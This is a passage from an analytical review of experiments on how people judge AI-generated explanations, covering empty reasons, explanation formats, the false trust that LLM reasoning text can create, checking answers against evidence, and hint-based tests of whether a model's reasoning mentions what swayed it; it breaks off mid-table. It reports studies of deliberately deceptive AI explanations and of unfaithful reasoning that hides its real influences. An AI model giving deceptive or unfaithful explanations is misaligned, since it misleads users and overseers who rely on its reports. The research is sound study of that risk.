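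Different audiences still need different amounts of evidence, because they use explanations to make different decisions. A developer who follows a wrong lead may lose an afternoon, whereas a regulator who fines a bank has to defend the decision on appeal. A developer deciding whether to withdraw a product should demand as much evidence as the regulator.

Readers also differ in whether they can assess the evidence for themselves. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) recommends describing what people know separately from what they need. In the loan case, for example, a regulator who has never heard of Shapley values can ask a specialist to check the scores, but that check won't show whether the postcode was a proxy for ethnicity.

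## Which features of form make an explanation convincing, whatever it contains?

Readers who can't check the evidence behind an explanation can still notice that it gives a reason, runs to several sentences, opens with a plan or uses technical terms. To test whether these features of form persuade people by themselves, experimenters have presented the same content in different forms, or kept an explanation's form and removed its content.

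### Empty reasons

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the best-known experiment with empty reasons. Experimenters asked people who were about to make copies to let them use the copying machine first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard either a real reason, that the experimenter was in a rush, or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". Anyone who wants to use a copying machine has to make copies, so the empty reason adds nothing to the request. Langer and colleagues called such information placebic, after the placebo.

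When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60 percent of people agreed to the request without a reason, 94 percent agreed when they heard the real reason and 93 percent when they heard the empty one. With 20 pages, 24 percent agreed whether they heard no reason or the empty one, and 42 percent agreed when they heard the real reason. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often respond to the familiar pattern of a request plus a reason, and attend to what the reason means only when something, such as a larger favour, prompts them to.

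*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985), a partial replication, found that people did attend to the meaning of the reason they were given. They agreed less often when the reason was something the person asking could have controlled. The original study is still influential. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, counted 1,514 citations and found recent papers in applied fields that cited it without scepticism. Letting a stranger copy five pages is also a small favour that doesn't require believing anything, so the original experiment measured compliance, not whether anyone found the reason credible.

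In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) showed 30 people a prototype app that recommended food, with real explanations, empty explanations or none. People reported similar levels of trust with empty and real explanations. But with three groups and only 30 people, the study could easily have missed a substantial difference.

Two larger studies also tested what people learned. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), online workers solved chess puzzles while a program corrected their mistakes. A useful explanation of a recommended move was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", meaning that the pawn attacks both pieces at once. The empty version was "This move is the most advantageous", which people already knew because the program recommended only the best moves. In *Beyond Satisfaction*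 (2025), by the same researchers, 189 Americans chose the ages at which imaginary people should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money. A useful explanation pointed out that someone with a long lifespan should start later to get larger monthly payments. An empty one repeated that starting at 70 would pay the most. After practising, participants in both studies took a test without explanations.

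| Explanations during practice | Chess score, practice | Chess score, test | Pension error in years, practice | Pension error in years, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 | 2.95 | 2.52 |

Participants earned higher chess scores by using fewer moves and less time. In both tests, people who had seen useful explanations did significantly better than people who had seen empty ones. Compared with people who had seen no explanations, they earned significantly higher bonuses in the pension study, but they did not make significantly smaller errors or get significantly higher chess scores. The chess result is also weaker than the pension result, because the researchers discarded 44 percent of the test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes.

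Participants' ratings didn't reflect these differences in learning. In the pension study, average satisfaction with the AI assistant was the same, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, for useful and empty explanations. Satisfaction was also almost unrelated to test errors (a correlation of −0.07). The chess study found no significant difference in satisfaction either, but its groups of about 30 were too small to show that the ratings were equal.

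Empty explanations did not make people significantly more satisfied than no explanation in either study. In the chess study, the group without explanations seemed slightly happier, if anything, although the paper's abstract presents the experiment as demonstrating that most explanations increase satisfaction whatever their quality. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. In the pension study, only the questions about the practice session went to everyone. On those questions, the small difference between the empty-explanation and no-explanation groups could easily have been chance (p = 0.61).

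The two papers' results differ for performance during practice. Chess players given empty explanations scored significantly higher than players given none, whereas in the pension study the group given empty explanations made slightly larger errors. The chess researchers suggest that the messages gave people confidence. The messages may also have drawn attention to the recommended move, which appeared in the same chat box. The chess players' advantage had disappeared by the test.

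In other studies too, an empty explanation was sometimes, but not always, more convincing than none. Shymanski and colleagues cite work by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations increased trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had. They also cite an experiment by Pias and colleagues in which people agreed with an AI classifier more often when it gave empty explanations than when it gave none.

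### The same content as text or as a picture

According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people tend to prefer explanations that are longer, cite more causes, or give the phenomenon a label that adds no information. This suggests that a paragraph might persuade people more than a chart with the same information.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict from grades, family background and debts whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then chose again. Some also saw how much each fact had counted towards the suggestion, shown as highlights in the data table, a bar chart or text. When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 43 percent of the time overall. Compared with no explanation, text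 multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and bar charts by 4.9, while highlights had no detectable effect.

The estimate of 6.5 for text is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.0 to 21.7, and it applies to people without experience of AI. For people with experience, the same statistical model implies that text multiplied the odds by only about 1.8. The researchers also collected the data in two rounds, and everyone in the text and bar chart groups took part in the second. For that round, the researchers replaced the simulated AI with a real model and calculated the explanations differently. Both AIs were right in 11 of 15 cases, but the other changes could still account for some of the apparent effect of format.

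Text explanations did not help inexperienced readers tell good advice from bad. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 77 percent of the time if it was right and 73 percent if it was wrong. Experienced readers were more selective, switching 51 percent of the time if it was right and 37 percent if it was wrong.

Most participants did not read every explanation closely. In the second round, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling readers to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 percent missed it. The researchers conceded that they had hidden it too well. It also appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and people generally spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with them. They evidently looked to explanations mainly when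 they disagreed with the AI.

Format made no difference in a study where people could test what they read. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, had 213 people adjust the settings of an imaginary machine to produce a soft-boiled egg. An optimisation program suggested settings, and a bar chart, a list of rules or text explained which were worth changing. People succeeded more often and in fewer attempts with any of these explanations than with none, and the three formats worked about equally well. Unlike the people judging students, who never found out whether they had been right, these participants learned after each attempt how the egg had turned out, so they had something better to go on than how convincing the explanation seemed.

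### Plans, subproblems and plain steps

Reasoning text can have more or less visible structure. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats, all written by the language model GPT-5:

- **Direct answer:** the model answers without being told to reason first.
- **Plain steps:** the model works through the problem after the prompt "Let's think step by step."
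- **Majority vote:** the model solves the problem five times, and the reader sees one solution that reached the most common answer, with the level of agreement.
- **Plan:** the model sets out a plan and then follows it.
- **Subproblems:** the model splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order.
- **Template:** the model takes a general method from earlier solutions and applies it.

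The problems involved arithmetic, logic or combining facts from several passages, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format. They planted a single error, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the texts. Fifty participants tried to find the errors in one problem, shown in all six formats. They also rated how far they would rely on the reasoning in another problem, and finally chose a favourite format.

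| Format | Chose it as favourite | Located the planted error | Reported an error in a correct text | Willingness to rely on it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 |
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 |
| Majority vote | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.37 |
| Plan | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 |
| Subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 |
| Template | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.54 |

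Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and subproblems but check plain steps more accurately. The preference is slight, with 13 people favouring plans, 11 subproblems and 11 plain steps. The gap was larger when people were asked which format gave them the most confidence in a decision, with 16 choosing plans, 15 subproblems and only four plain steps. But when participants rated each format separately, they were most willing to rely on plain steps. Structure seems to have impressed them more when they looked back and compared formats than when they were reading.

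The evidence on finding errors is strongest for the difference between plain steps and plans. Subproblems helped people locate a planted error almost as well as plain steps did, but led to more false alarms. Each participant judged each format only once, sometimes with an error and sometimes without, so the percentages are based on few judgements. The false-alarm rates probably represent about two people for plain steps and five for subproblems.

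The errors also differed between formats. In problems that combined facts from several passages, the researchers planted errors only in the subproblem and template versions. If those errors were harder to spot, the template format may look worse than it is. This difference can't explain the poor result for plans, which had errors in the same arithmetic and logic problems as plain steps.

Presenting an explanation as a plan didn't help readers see which steps matter. Lim and colleagues measured how far participants agreed on which step led most directly to the answer, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Plain steps scored 0.30, plans 0.26 and templates 0.11. Levy and colleagues' participants also struggled to work out which sentence of a reasoning text mattered, and headings apparently don't solve the problem.

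### Irrelevant neuroscience

Technical language can also impress people when it adds nothing. In 2008, the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological phenomena, each followed by a good or bad explanation. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones restated the finding, according to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. Half of each kind also included irrelevant neuroscience. Adding the neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to people without advanced training, especially when the explanations were bad, but not to experts.

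The irrelevant passages mostly restated what readers already knew in terms of the brain. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes further experiments by Weisberg's group in which people compared a good explanation with a bad one. They usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. Any reference to the brain had this effect, even without jargon.

Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, wrote that attempts to replicate the persuasive effects of neuroscience and brain images had largely failed. In their own experiments, people found a neuroscience study persuasive when its result fit their beliefs, and criticised the same study when it didn't. The replication record is worst for brain images. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists two reviews and several other studies that failed to reproduce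 an influential finding that such images make scientific claims more convincing. There is better support for the effect of irrelevant neuroscience in written explanations, which Weisberg's group found repeatedly, but this effect may depend on whether readers already like the conclusion.

Explanations of neural networks can be circular in the same way. Suppose someone says that the balloon model declined because its "refusal neurons" became active. If they are called refusal neurons only because they are active when the model refuses, the explanation just restates the refusal in technical terms. Researchers could test whether such language persuades people by copying Weisberg's design. They would write good and circular explanations of a model's behaviour, add irrelevant details about layers and neurons to half of each kind, and compare how laypeople and engineers rate them.

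It is unclear whether anyone has run this experiment. Ehsan and colleagues' robot study comes close, but its unlabelled numbers were obscure rather than irrelevant. The AI students in that study trusted the numbers, which gives some reason to doubt that engineers would be as hard to fool as Weisberg's experts, who knew enough to see that the neuroscience was irrelevant.

### How much the content matters

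Readers do notice some faults in content. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's verdict, "This is true" or "This is false", and could change their rating. Some also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model. These reasons justified the verdicts rather than explaining GPT-3's behaviour. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

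Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. Danry and colleagues then looked at whether the reason, if true, would prove the verdict. In one example, the headline was that Planned Parenthood, a US abortion provider, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The AI says this is true because the organisation had announced a bus tour with a different name. Even if it had, that wouldn't show that the headline was true.

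People believed false headlines less when the reason failed to support the verdict in this way (coefficient −0.35, p = 0.02). One sentence in the paper calls this an increase in belief, but the negative coefficient and the rest of the paper show a decrease. So some readers checked whether the reason supported the conclusion. The empty reason at the copying machine gave no such support. However, when the AI used a faulty argument to dismiss a true headline, there was no sign that the fault protected readers. A designer could make weak arguments easier to spot by showing the case against an answer beside the case for it, as in the two-sided explanations tested in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*.

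The claim in the paper's title, that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones, is less secure. Danry and colleagues measured how far people's ratings moved. Someone who gives a true headline a 4 can rise by only one point after an honest explanation but can fall by three after a deceptive one. Deceptive explanations may therefore have moved ratings further partly because the ratings had more room to move in that direction. The trivia items also raise doubts about the paper's fact-checking. The paper classes "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are bright orange. The results for headlines don't depend on this item.

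Several experiments with visual explanations and classifiers also varied the content:

- Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated the accuracy of an image classifier when its explanations made little sense to them.
- In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), nonsensical explanations produced the most mistrust of a classifier that was right 76 percent of the time. No explanation, good or bad, made people trust one that was right 3 percent of the time.
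- In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people guessed ages from photographs with a model's help. Faulty explanations did not significantly reduce their trust in its predictions. Participants rated the explanations 5.37 out of 7 when they were sound and still gave them 4.71 when they were random, although the random ones plainly didn't focus on the face.

Bad content thus lowers trust in some tasks, but readers barely notice it in others. They may be better at noticing it when an explanation conflicts with something they already know, such as how often a classifier is wrong.

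Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, tested "bogus" explanations, which are plausible but entirely unfaithful. They asked 80 people whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last, then showed them the predictions of an AI that was right half the time. Half of the participants also saw a fluent reason for each prediction, which ChatGPT had based on a line of the lyrics that the researchers picked at random.

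Seven of the 40 people who saw bogus reasons switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw none. The difference could easily be chance, though it is sometimes read as evidence that the bogus reasons put people off. On average, both groups switched in only 8 percent of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The group with bogus reasons had also happened to do better before seeing any predictions (70 percent correct against 63 percent), so it needed less help.

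The people who saw bogus reasons reported slightly more trust in the AI, although only 31 participants across both groups completed that questionnaire. Few seemed to realise that the reasons were bogus. Some reasons praised the singer's delivery, even though participants had read that the AI knew only the artist, country and lyrics. None of the 23 people who commented on the explanations pointed this out, and ten called them at least somewhat plausible. Participants resisted the AI because they preferred their own judgement.

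Another way to separate content from form is to give readers a real explanation of the wrong case. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) did this with forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. Their readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, instructed to judge the forecasts as someone with a limited background in statistics would. People may respond to the explanations differently.

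In an experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, models estimated how large each forecast's error was. Their accuracy was 45.0 percent without an explanation, 47.9 percent with the right one and 45.8 percent with one written for a different week, and none of the differences was significant. Their average confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever its content. But the increase for the wrong explanation narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and in another of their experiments even the right explanation did not raise confidence significantly.

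The effect was clearer when the researchers gave the forecasting model false figures for past consumption, very low in winter and very high in summer. The language models had to say whether each forecast was reliable. They recognised 30 percent of the bad forecasts when they saw only the data, but 15 percent when they also had an explanation. With normal data, explanations raised the share of forecasts they correctly called reliable from 95 to 98 percent, so explanations made them more likely to accept both good and bad forecasts. The explanations for the bad forecasts matched their cases and described how the forecasting model had used its inputs, but they presented the false figures as if nothing were wrong.

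## Do explanations help readers tell when a model is wrong?

An explanation helps readers judge a model's answers if it leads them to accept more of the right ones or fewer of the wrong ones. If it makes them accept both more often by the same amount, they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is easy to miss when the model is usually right, because people who agree with it more often will also be right more often.

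*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in the earlier experiments where explanations had improved decisions, the AI alone had outperformed both people alone and people working with it. Participants could have done better by always agreeing with the AI. Bansal and colleagues instead used an AI about as accurate as its users, on three sets of tasks that included judging the sentiment of a text and answering logic questions. People working with the AI were more accurate than either alone. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

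### Exam answers that readers could not check

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, by Vardhan Palod, Upasana Biswas and Subbarao Kambhampati, tests whether this is also true of the explanations that language models write. The researchers recruited high-school graduates, who knew some science but were unlikely to be able to solve the problems. These came from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people saw different things with the answers:

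- **Answer only:** no explanation.
- **Reasoning text:** everything R1 had written before answering.
- **Summary:** a short version of the reasoning text by another model, similar to what the large AI companies show their users.
- **One-sided explanation:** an argument that the answer was correct, which a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote afterwards.
- **Two-sided explanation:** V3's arguments for and against the answer.

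The main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let R be the share of right answers that a group accepted, and W the share of wrong ones. Everyone saw equal numbers of each, so

false trust = W / (R + W).

Someone who accepted everything would score 50 percent.

| Readers saw | Right answers accepted (R) | Wrong answers accepted (W) | False trust | Correct judgements |
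|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. Their figures for reasoning text don't support this. It raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. Another table in the paper gives slightly different values for R and for the share of correct judgements, A. Since A is the average of R and 1 − W,

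W = 1 − 2A + R.

This gives 53 percent for the answer alone and 55 percent for reasoning text, a rise of only two points.

The group that saw no explanation had the highest false trust, although the paper's introduction says that reasoning text and one-sided explanations significantly increased it. A footnote suggests that these readers knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones without an explanation. But the other groups had no more prior knowledge, so if the footnote is right, the explanations must have helped them judge the answers. The introduction's claim fits one-sided explanations somewhat better than reasoning text, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by four points, but they also raised acceptance of right answers by 14.

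This isn't good evidence that reasoning text helps, either. Each percentage for R and W comes from about 100 judgements, and the paper tests every group only against the two-sided group, not against the group with no explanation. In a simple comparison of proportions, the 15-point gain on right answers is just significant (p ≈ 0.03), but this overstates the evidence because it treats four judgements by the same person as independent. For wrong answers, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the study could have missed considerable harm from reasoning text.

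The researchers made 12 comparisons with the two-sided group, not counting ratings of helpfulness, and two were significant. People who saw two-sided explanations made more correct judgements than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032), and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw one-sided explanations (p = 0.017). Both results are fragile, because simpler comparisons in the same appendix give ranges that include zero difference.

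### The case for and against

Two-sided explanations did help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers who saw these explanations accepted 57.3 percent of answers, the same share as readers who saw only the answer. But the readers with explanations accepted about seven more of the 96 right answers and about seven fewer of the 96 wrong ones.

According to Palod and colleagues, only two-sided explanations genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong. Yet people made just as many correct judgements with reasoning text (p = 0.93). Which of the two is better depends on the model. If it answers a share q of problems correctly, the reader's accuracy is

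qR + (1 − q)(1 − W).

If R and W stayed as they were in the experiment and the model was right 90 percent of the time, readers would judge 72 percent of its answers correctly with reasoning text and 66 percent with two-sided explanations. If the model was right 30 percent of the time, two-sided explanations would be slightly ahead, at 57 percent against 55. In practice, R and W would probably change as people learned how reliable the model was. Two-sided explanations may also be preferable where accepting a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one.

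In the paper's example, R1 evaluated an integral correctly, and V3 argued against the answer by saying that a symmetry argument "might be misapplied". V3 also listed slips that somebody could make in the working, but found none that R1 had made. V3 had instructions to argue both sides of every answer, so the presence of objections is no evidence that an answer is wrong. This limits the method, because readers have to judge how good the objections are, and that is difficult for someone who can't solve the problem.

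Reasoning text did slightly better than two-sided explanations among readers who said they could not solve a problem (58.9 percent correct judgements, against 56.7). Two-sided explanations did best among readers who thought they could solve the problem given time (64.0 percent, against 47.4 for the answer alone). These subgroups are small, and the paper doesn't test the differences between them.

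The researchers also asked readers whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Readers said yes most often for the one-sided explanations, at 83.0 percent, compared with 56.5 percent for the reasoning texts. Yet V3 wrote the one-sided explanations from only the problem and R1's answer, so it had no information about how R1 had reached that answer.

Readers also judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning text helpful. In those cases they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers and judged 55.8 percent correctly. When they found the text unhelpful, they accepted 35.6 percent and judged 66.7 percent correctly. But they rated the text after judging the answer, so they may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

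### Reasons and links from an assistant

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. Nine thought its responses gave a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Some got this impression from the step-by-step layout of the maths, others from the sources it cited. One said that a citation implies "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". A participant who disagreed said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

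The paper says that people who knew little about language models were especially likely to mistake a model's justification of its answer for an account of how it reached that answer. Its list of participants gives this claim little support, because four of the nine who made this mistake were in the more knowledgeable half of the group.

ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 tasks in the first part of the study, and in nine of these the participant ended up agreeing with it. Participants then repeated the tasks in a second part, after seeing suggestions for follow-up questions, such as a request for sources. Over both parts, there were 11 cases where people reached the right answer after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of them they had checked sources. One task was to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as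 many as the one before. ChatGPT got the board's size wrong, and a participant believed its answer until they saw the correct size in a source.

Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment with 308 Americans and a fictional assistant called Theta. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions after seeing Theta's response to each, which was wrong half the time. Some responses included an explanation, some three links to real, generally accurate web pages, and some both. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to be more believable than the right ones.

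| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Without links, explanations raised agreement with Theta by 11 points when it was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The smaller rise, on its own, could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15 in a simple comparison). People's overall accuracy rose slightly, from 44.5 to 47.7 percent.

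That small rise combines two effects, because three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Counting responses with and without links, people agreed with 73 percent of the wrong answers that had no explanation, 83 percent of those with a consistent explanation and 70 percent of those with a contradictory one. Consistent explanations therefore did mislead people. The contradictions may have kept people from being misled, but the researchers had not planted them, and people may have found the three questions where they occurred easier anyway.

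In one contradictory response, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. It then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes the share about half. Some participants pointed out the contradiction. But across the three contradictory responses, participants still accepted the wrong answer 70 percent of the time.

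Readers' opinions of the explanations did not indicate whether the answers were right. When there were no links, they rated how well a response justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 if Theta was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. Explanations also made readers less interested in asking follow-up questions that might have exposed an error. When Theta was wrong, they wanted to ask one 65 percent of the time if it gave only an answer, but 28 percent of the time if it included an explanation.

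Links were the only addition that increased agreement with Theta's correct answers and reduced agreement with its wrong ones, but 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who didn't. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, and most of them still kept Theta's wrong answer. Adding an explanation undid most of the benefit of links, raising agreement with wrong answers from 68.2 percent with links alone to 76.9 percent.

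### The argument from cheap checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. If an AI says that a maze has a way through but gives no explanation, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking one is quick. A valid path confirms the AI's answer, but a path that crosses a wall shows only that the explanation is wrong, because there may still be another way through.

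Most explanations don't work like this. If an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists the factors that counted most, the list may describe the prediction accurately, but nobody can use it to check whether the defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from earlier studies, looking for cases where people and AI together did better than either alone. The explanations allowed checking in only five tasks. All five showed a benefit from the explanations, and none of the other 24 showed a clear one. This match may partly reflect how the tasks were classified, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, and the studies' results were already published.

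*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger evidence because it varied the effort needed to check the AI's answers. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exits of mazes with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers when they had explanations, since using these to check the AI now saved more work. Explanations also helped more when they were easier to read, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers earned them more money. In the last study, people valued explanations more when the mazes were hard and when the explanations were easy to understand.

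Vasconcelos and colleagues see accepting an answer unchecked as a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. In a simplified version of their account, let e be the probability that the AI is wrong, B the value of avoiding an error and c the cost of a check that always finds one. Checking is worthwhile when

eB > c.

In the exam experiment, e was one half and a correct judgement earned 25 cents. Even a perfect check was therefore worth only 12.5 cents on average, too little to get most people to work through a page of unfamiliar calculus.

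The account explains why explanations helped so little in the exam experiment. In Lim and colleagues' comparison of six formats, by contrast, readers found nearly every planted error in plain steps, but the problems in that study were much easier to follow. The account also fits the results for links, which helped even though few people opened them.

The Brazil response is harder to explain, because anyone could have checked it by comparing two numbers on the screen. Part of the reason may be that Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same $3.75, whether or not their answers were correct. But people must also suspect that something needs checking before they consider whether it's worth the effort. A fluent explanation can remove that suspicion, and then it makes no difference how easy the check is.

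### Putting the documents on the screen

Designers can make checking easier by showing people the evidence itself. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess a language model's verdicts on eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw the verdict, the model's certainty as a percentage, and two boxes they could open to see the documents the model had used. They then chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

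One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The model classified this as false, with 31 percent certainty. One group read an explanation of the verdict, which was that the claim misrepresented a quotation and that a windmill on a good site could, within three years, generate as much energy as it took to build. Another group read an explanation of the uncertainty, which listed phrases in the documents that agreed or conflicted with the claim. A third group saw only the verdict and the percentage in words.

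| Explanation | Used the prediction when it was right | Used the prediction when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the predictions. All three groups were much better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones than the readers of exam answers were. Warren and colleagues plausibly credit the documents, but every participant had access to them, so we can't tell from the experiment how much they helped. The displayed certainty may also have helped, and participants could choose to do more research, which commits a person to less than calling an answer wrong.

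The experiment does show that people will read evidence when it is close at hand. Of the participants, 64 percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies with links to outside websites, people followed the links between 10 and 28 percent of the time. Participants said they used the documents in 68 percent of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen. The two groups with real explanations said they used those in about 60 percent.

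Explanations seem to have replaced some reading of the documents. Without one, 83 percent of people opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the two groups that had explanations. Those groups were not detectably less accurate, perhaps because these explanations quoted or summarised the documents and so showed people where to look. With longer documents, a system could quote selectively and fewer readers would notice.

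Readers still had to decide whether to believe the documents. Warren and colleagues had removed the sources' names and told participants to consider all the documents reasonably reliable. Participants tried to guess the sources anyway, from the format, language and especially the use of statistics. One participant usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the screen identified a source as respectable.

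Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested how people respond when a system tells them plainly where its answer came from. They showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers to the same question. The researchers generated the better answer from relevant documents, and the worse one either from documents that covered a single aspect of the topic or from the model's memory alone. Workers said which answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair with explanations and decided again. They preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 of 300 with them.

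This is a large effect, but the explanations were more like warning labels than reasons. Some described an answer as having "no traceable origin", and every label was accurate by design. A system that can't detect its own poor answers couldn't supply such labels. Asking people the same question again right after a warning also suggests to them that they should change their minds. Six workers made 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the result depends heavily on a few people.

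Even with the labels, workers did not prefer the better answer 45 percent of the time. Some favoured the worse one because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Others saw no need for sources on matters of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best.

### Checking the answer and checking the explanation

Fok and Weld regard an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's reasoning as largely irrelevant to deciding whether to accept an answer. For example, a path through a maze proves that there is a way out, regardless of how the AI found the path.

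Readers sometimes confuse checking an answer with learning how the model reached it. One participant in the fact-checking experiment wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Comparing an explanation with the documents can expose an error in the explanation, which may be a good reason not to use the verdict. But the model may not have made that error in reaching the verdict. To find out, the participant would have had to change the passage that the explanation relied on and run the model again.

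## Can a model's account of itself be tested?

Researchers test self-explanations in two main ways. One is to change part of the input and run the model again. If the answer changes, a faithful explanation should mention the part of the input that was changed. The other, called simulatability, is to show a reader the explanation and have her predict the model's answers to new questions. Her predictions should be more accurate than those of a reader who hasn't seen the explanation. Like other measures of faithfulness, both tests are indirect.

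### Does the explanation mention what moved the answer?

In the most common version of the first test, researchers plant a hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Pick a different answer at random and add a hint that favours it, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A."
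3. Ask again, and keep only the questions where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the new reasoning text mentions the hint.

The model always chose the likeliest next word, so a text that argues for the new answer without mentioning the professor has left out what made the difference. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sorts the possible results of such a test into four cases:

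| | Explanation mentions the change | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
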